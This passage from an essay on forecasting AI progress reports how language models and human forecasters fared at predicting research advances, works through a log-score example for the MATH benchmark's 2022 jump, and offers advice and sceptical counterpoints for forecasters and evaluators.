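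The models were best at choosing the method. GPT-5.4 picked the right one of four options 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This is weaker evidence that models can predict surprises of source than it looks, because nobody gives a real forecaster a list that contains the answer. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method itself, its proposals were often plausible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the one that worked.

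When asked whether an advance would happen, no model scored above 53 percent, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. These scores may not measure foresight alone. GPT-5.4 did hardly better on advances made before its training data ended, which it could have read about. Many of the questions also concern one narrow finding or a slightly altered version of it, so a model could understand the direction of a field well and still fail.

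All six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Giving the average date of the advances every time would have beaten all six, though no forecaster could have known that date beforehand. The human forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH also erred in this direction. In another test, Wu and colleagues told the models that the best OSWorld score in April 2026 was 79.6 percent and asked when it would reach 83 percent. Every model gave a date later than the actual one, which was the following month.

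People did better under similar conditions. On 100 advances in AI, with the same background material, they were right about whether an advance would happen 73 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the oldest kind of model in the study, and many of the events had already happened when the participants answered. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but they may still have vaguely remembered some of the events. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people would do against the models of late 2026.

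### A worked forecast with room for a jump

All the trend methods can miss a new technique, but a forecaster can allow for one without knowing what it will be. The MATH forecast for June 2022 illustrates this. It was 12.7 percent, and the result was 50.3 percent. The log score suits this example because it can grade a forecast that covers a range of possible results. It is the natural logarithm of the probability density, here per percentage point, that the forecaster gave to the actual result. Higher is better, and a forecaster who treated the result as nearly impossible gets a very low score.

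The weights and spreads below are illustrative and not the contest's own. The narrow forecast is a bell curve centred on 12.7 with a standard deviation of 4 points. The wider forecast puts 85 percent of its weight on that curve and spreads the other 15 percent evenly between 20 and 70, in case a method from outside the current trend causes a jump.

The value 50.3 is 9.4 standard deviations from the centre of the narrow forecast, which gives that forecast a log score of −46.5. The wider forecast has a density of 0.15 / 50 = 0.003 there, so its log score is −5.8. If no jump comes, the wider forecast has 85 percent of the narrow one's density, so its log score is lower by −ln(0.85) = 0.16.

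| Result in June 2022 | Narrow forecast | With 15% for a jump | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3% (the real result) | −46.5 | −5.8 | +40.7 |
| 12.7% (progress as expected) | −2.3 | −2.5 | −0.16 |
| 6.9% (no progress since 2021) | −3.4 | −3.5 | −0.16 |

The gain of 40.7 comes mostly from the thin tail of the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 4, the narrow forecast would score −14.0 and the gain would shrink to 8.2. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who gave a jump a 1 percent chance. Against that forecaster, the 15 percent forecast gains ln(15) = 2.7 if the jump comes and loses 0.15 if it doesn't. Over many questions, it scores higher if jumps occur in more than about one in 19.

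Nobody knows how often benchmarks jump. MATH was chosen as the example because it jumped, so it can't be evidence of how often others do. The wider forecast didn't predict Minerva's result either. Its median is 13.6 percent, close to the narrower forecast's 12.7 percent, so anyone who read only the median would have been just as surprised.

### Advice for forecasters and evaluators

The best evidence for giving a capability a 15 percent chance rather than 1 percent usually comes from outside its field. The Switchboard result in speech recognition, for example, came a year before AlexNet in image recognition. A forecaster can check whether a method has recently outperformed the alternatives in a field with similar data and whether the new field now has what the method needs.

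Some of these ingredients become available to many fields at once, such as cheaper chips and larger collections of web text. Another is a training method that works wherever software can check the answers, including in mathematics, programming and computer security. When one of these ingredients changes, a forecaster should revise the forecasts for all the fields that use it.

Evaluators can look for untargeted abilities by testing each new general model on tasks its developers did not aim at. One attempt with one instruction is not enough, as PaLM's translations showed. A little fine-tuning can also reveal an ability that is about to appear. Later versions of the same model need new tests. Weak results, such as GPT-2's French, are also worth recording.

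Forecasters should also predict pace and order separately. Besides giving a date for each task, they can give the probability that AI will be able to do one task before another, and score those probabilities on their own. If overall progress is faster than expected, all the dates will be wrong, but the order may still be right. Asking about order directly would have shown more clearly how participants in AI Digest's survey misjudged software repair and security tasks.

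Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observation will trigger a reassessment of a trend that may break. One of their examples is an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. Such a trigger prevents people from explaining away the first results that contradict their trend, but it doesn't predict the break.

A sceptic can object that most of this is too vague to improve a forecast. A forecaster told to "watch neighbouring fields" still doesn't know which field or method to watch. A dozen specialised fields allow 132 possible transfers from one to another, and researchers try many of them every year. After a surprise, someone can always find the paper that should have been a warning. But a forecaster who reads everything will see far more false warnings than true ones, though nobody has counted the false ones.

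The record of simple methods supports the sceptic. In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend gave more accurate forecasts than typical experts and superforecasters did, though they were free to consider neighbouring fields. Adding 15 percent for a jump to every forecast would have improved the MATH forecast and made most others slightly worse.

The advice can be tested if it produces a specific forecast, such as a 30 percent chance that a named method from one field will hold the best score on a named benchmark in another by a certain date. A trial could also test it by giving half of a group of forecasters a monthly summary of results from neighbouring fields, then comparing the two halves' scores on the same questions. None of the surveys and contests since 2016 included such a comparison. Until one does, a sceptic can reasonably keep extrapolating the trend and widen the range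 around it.
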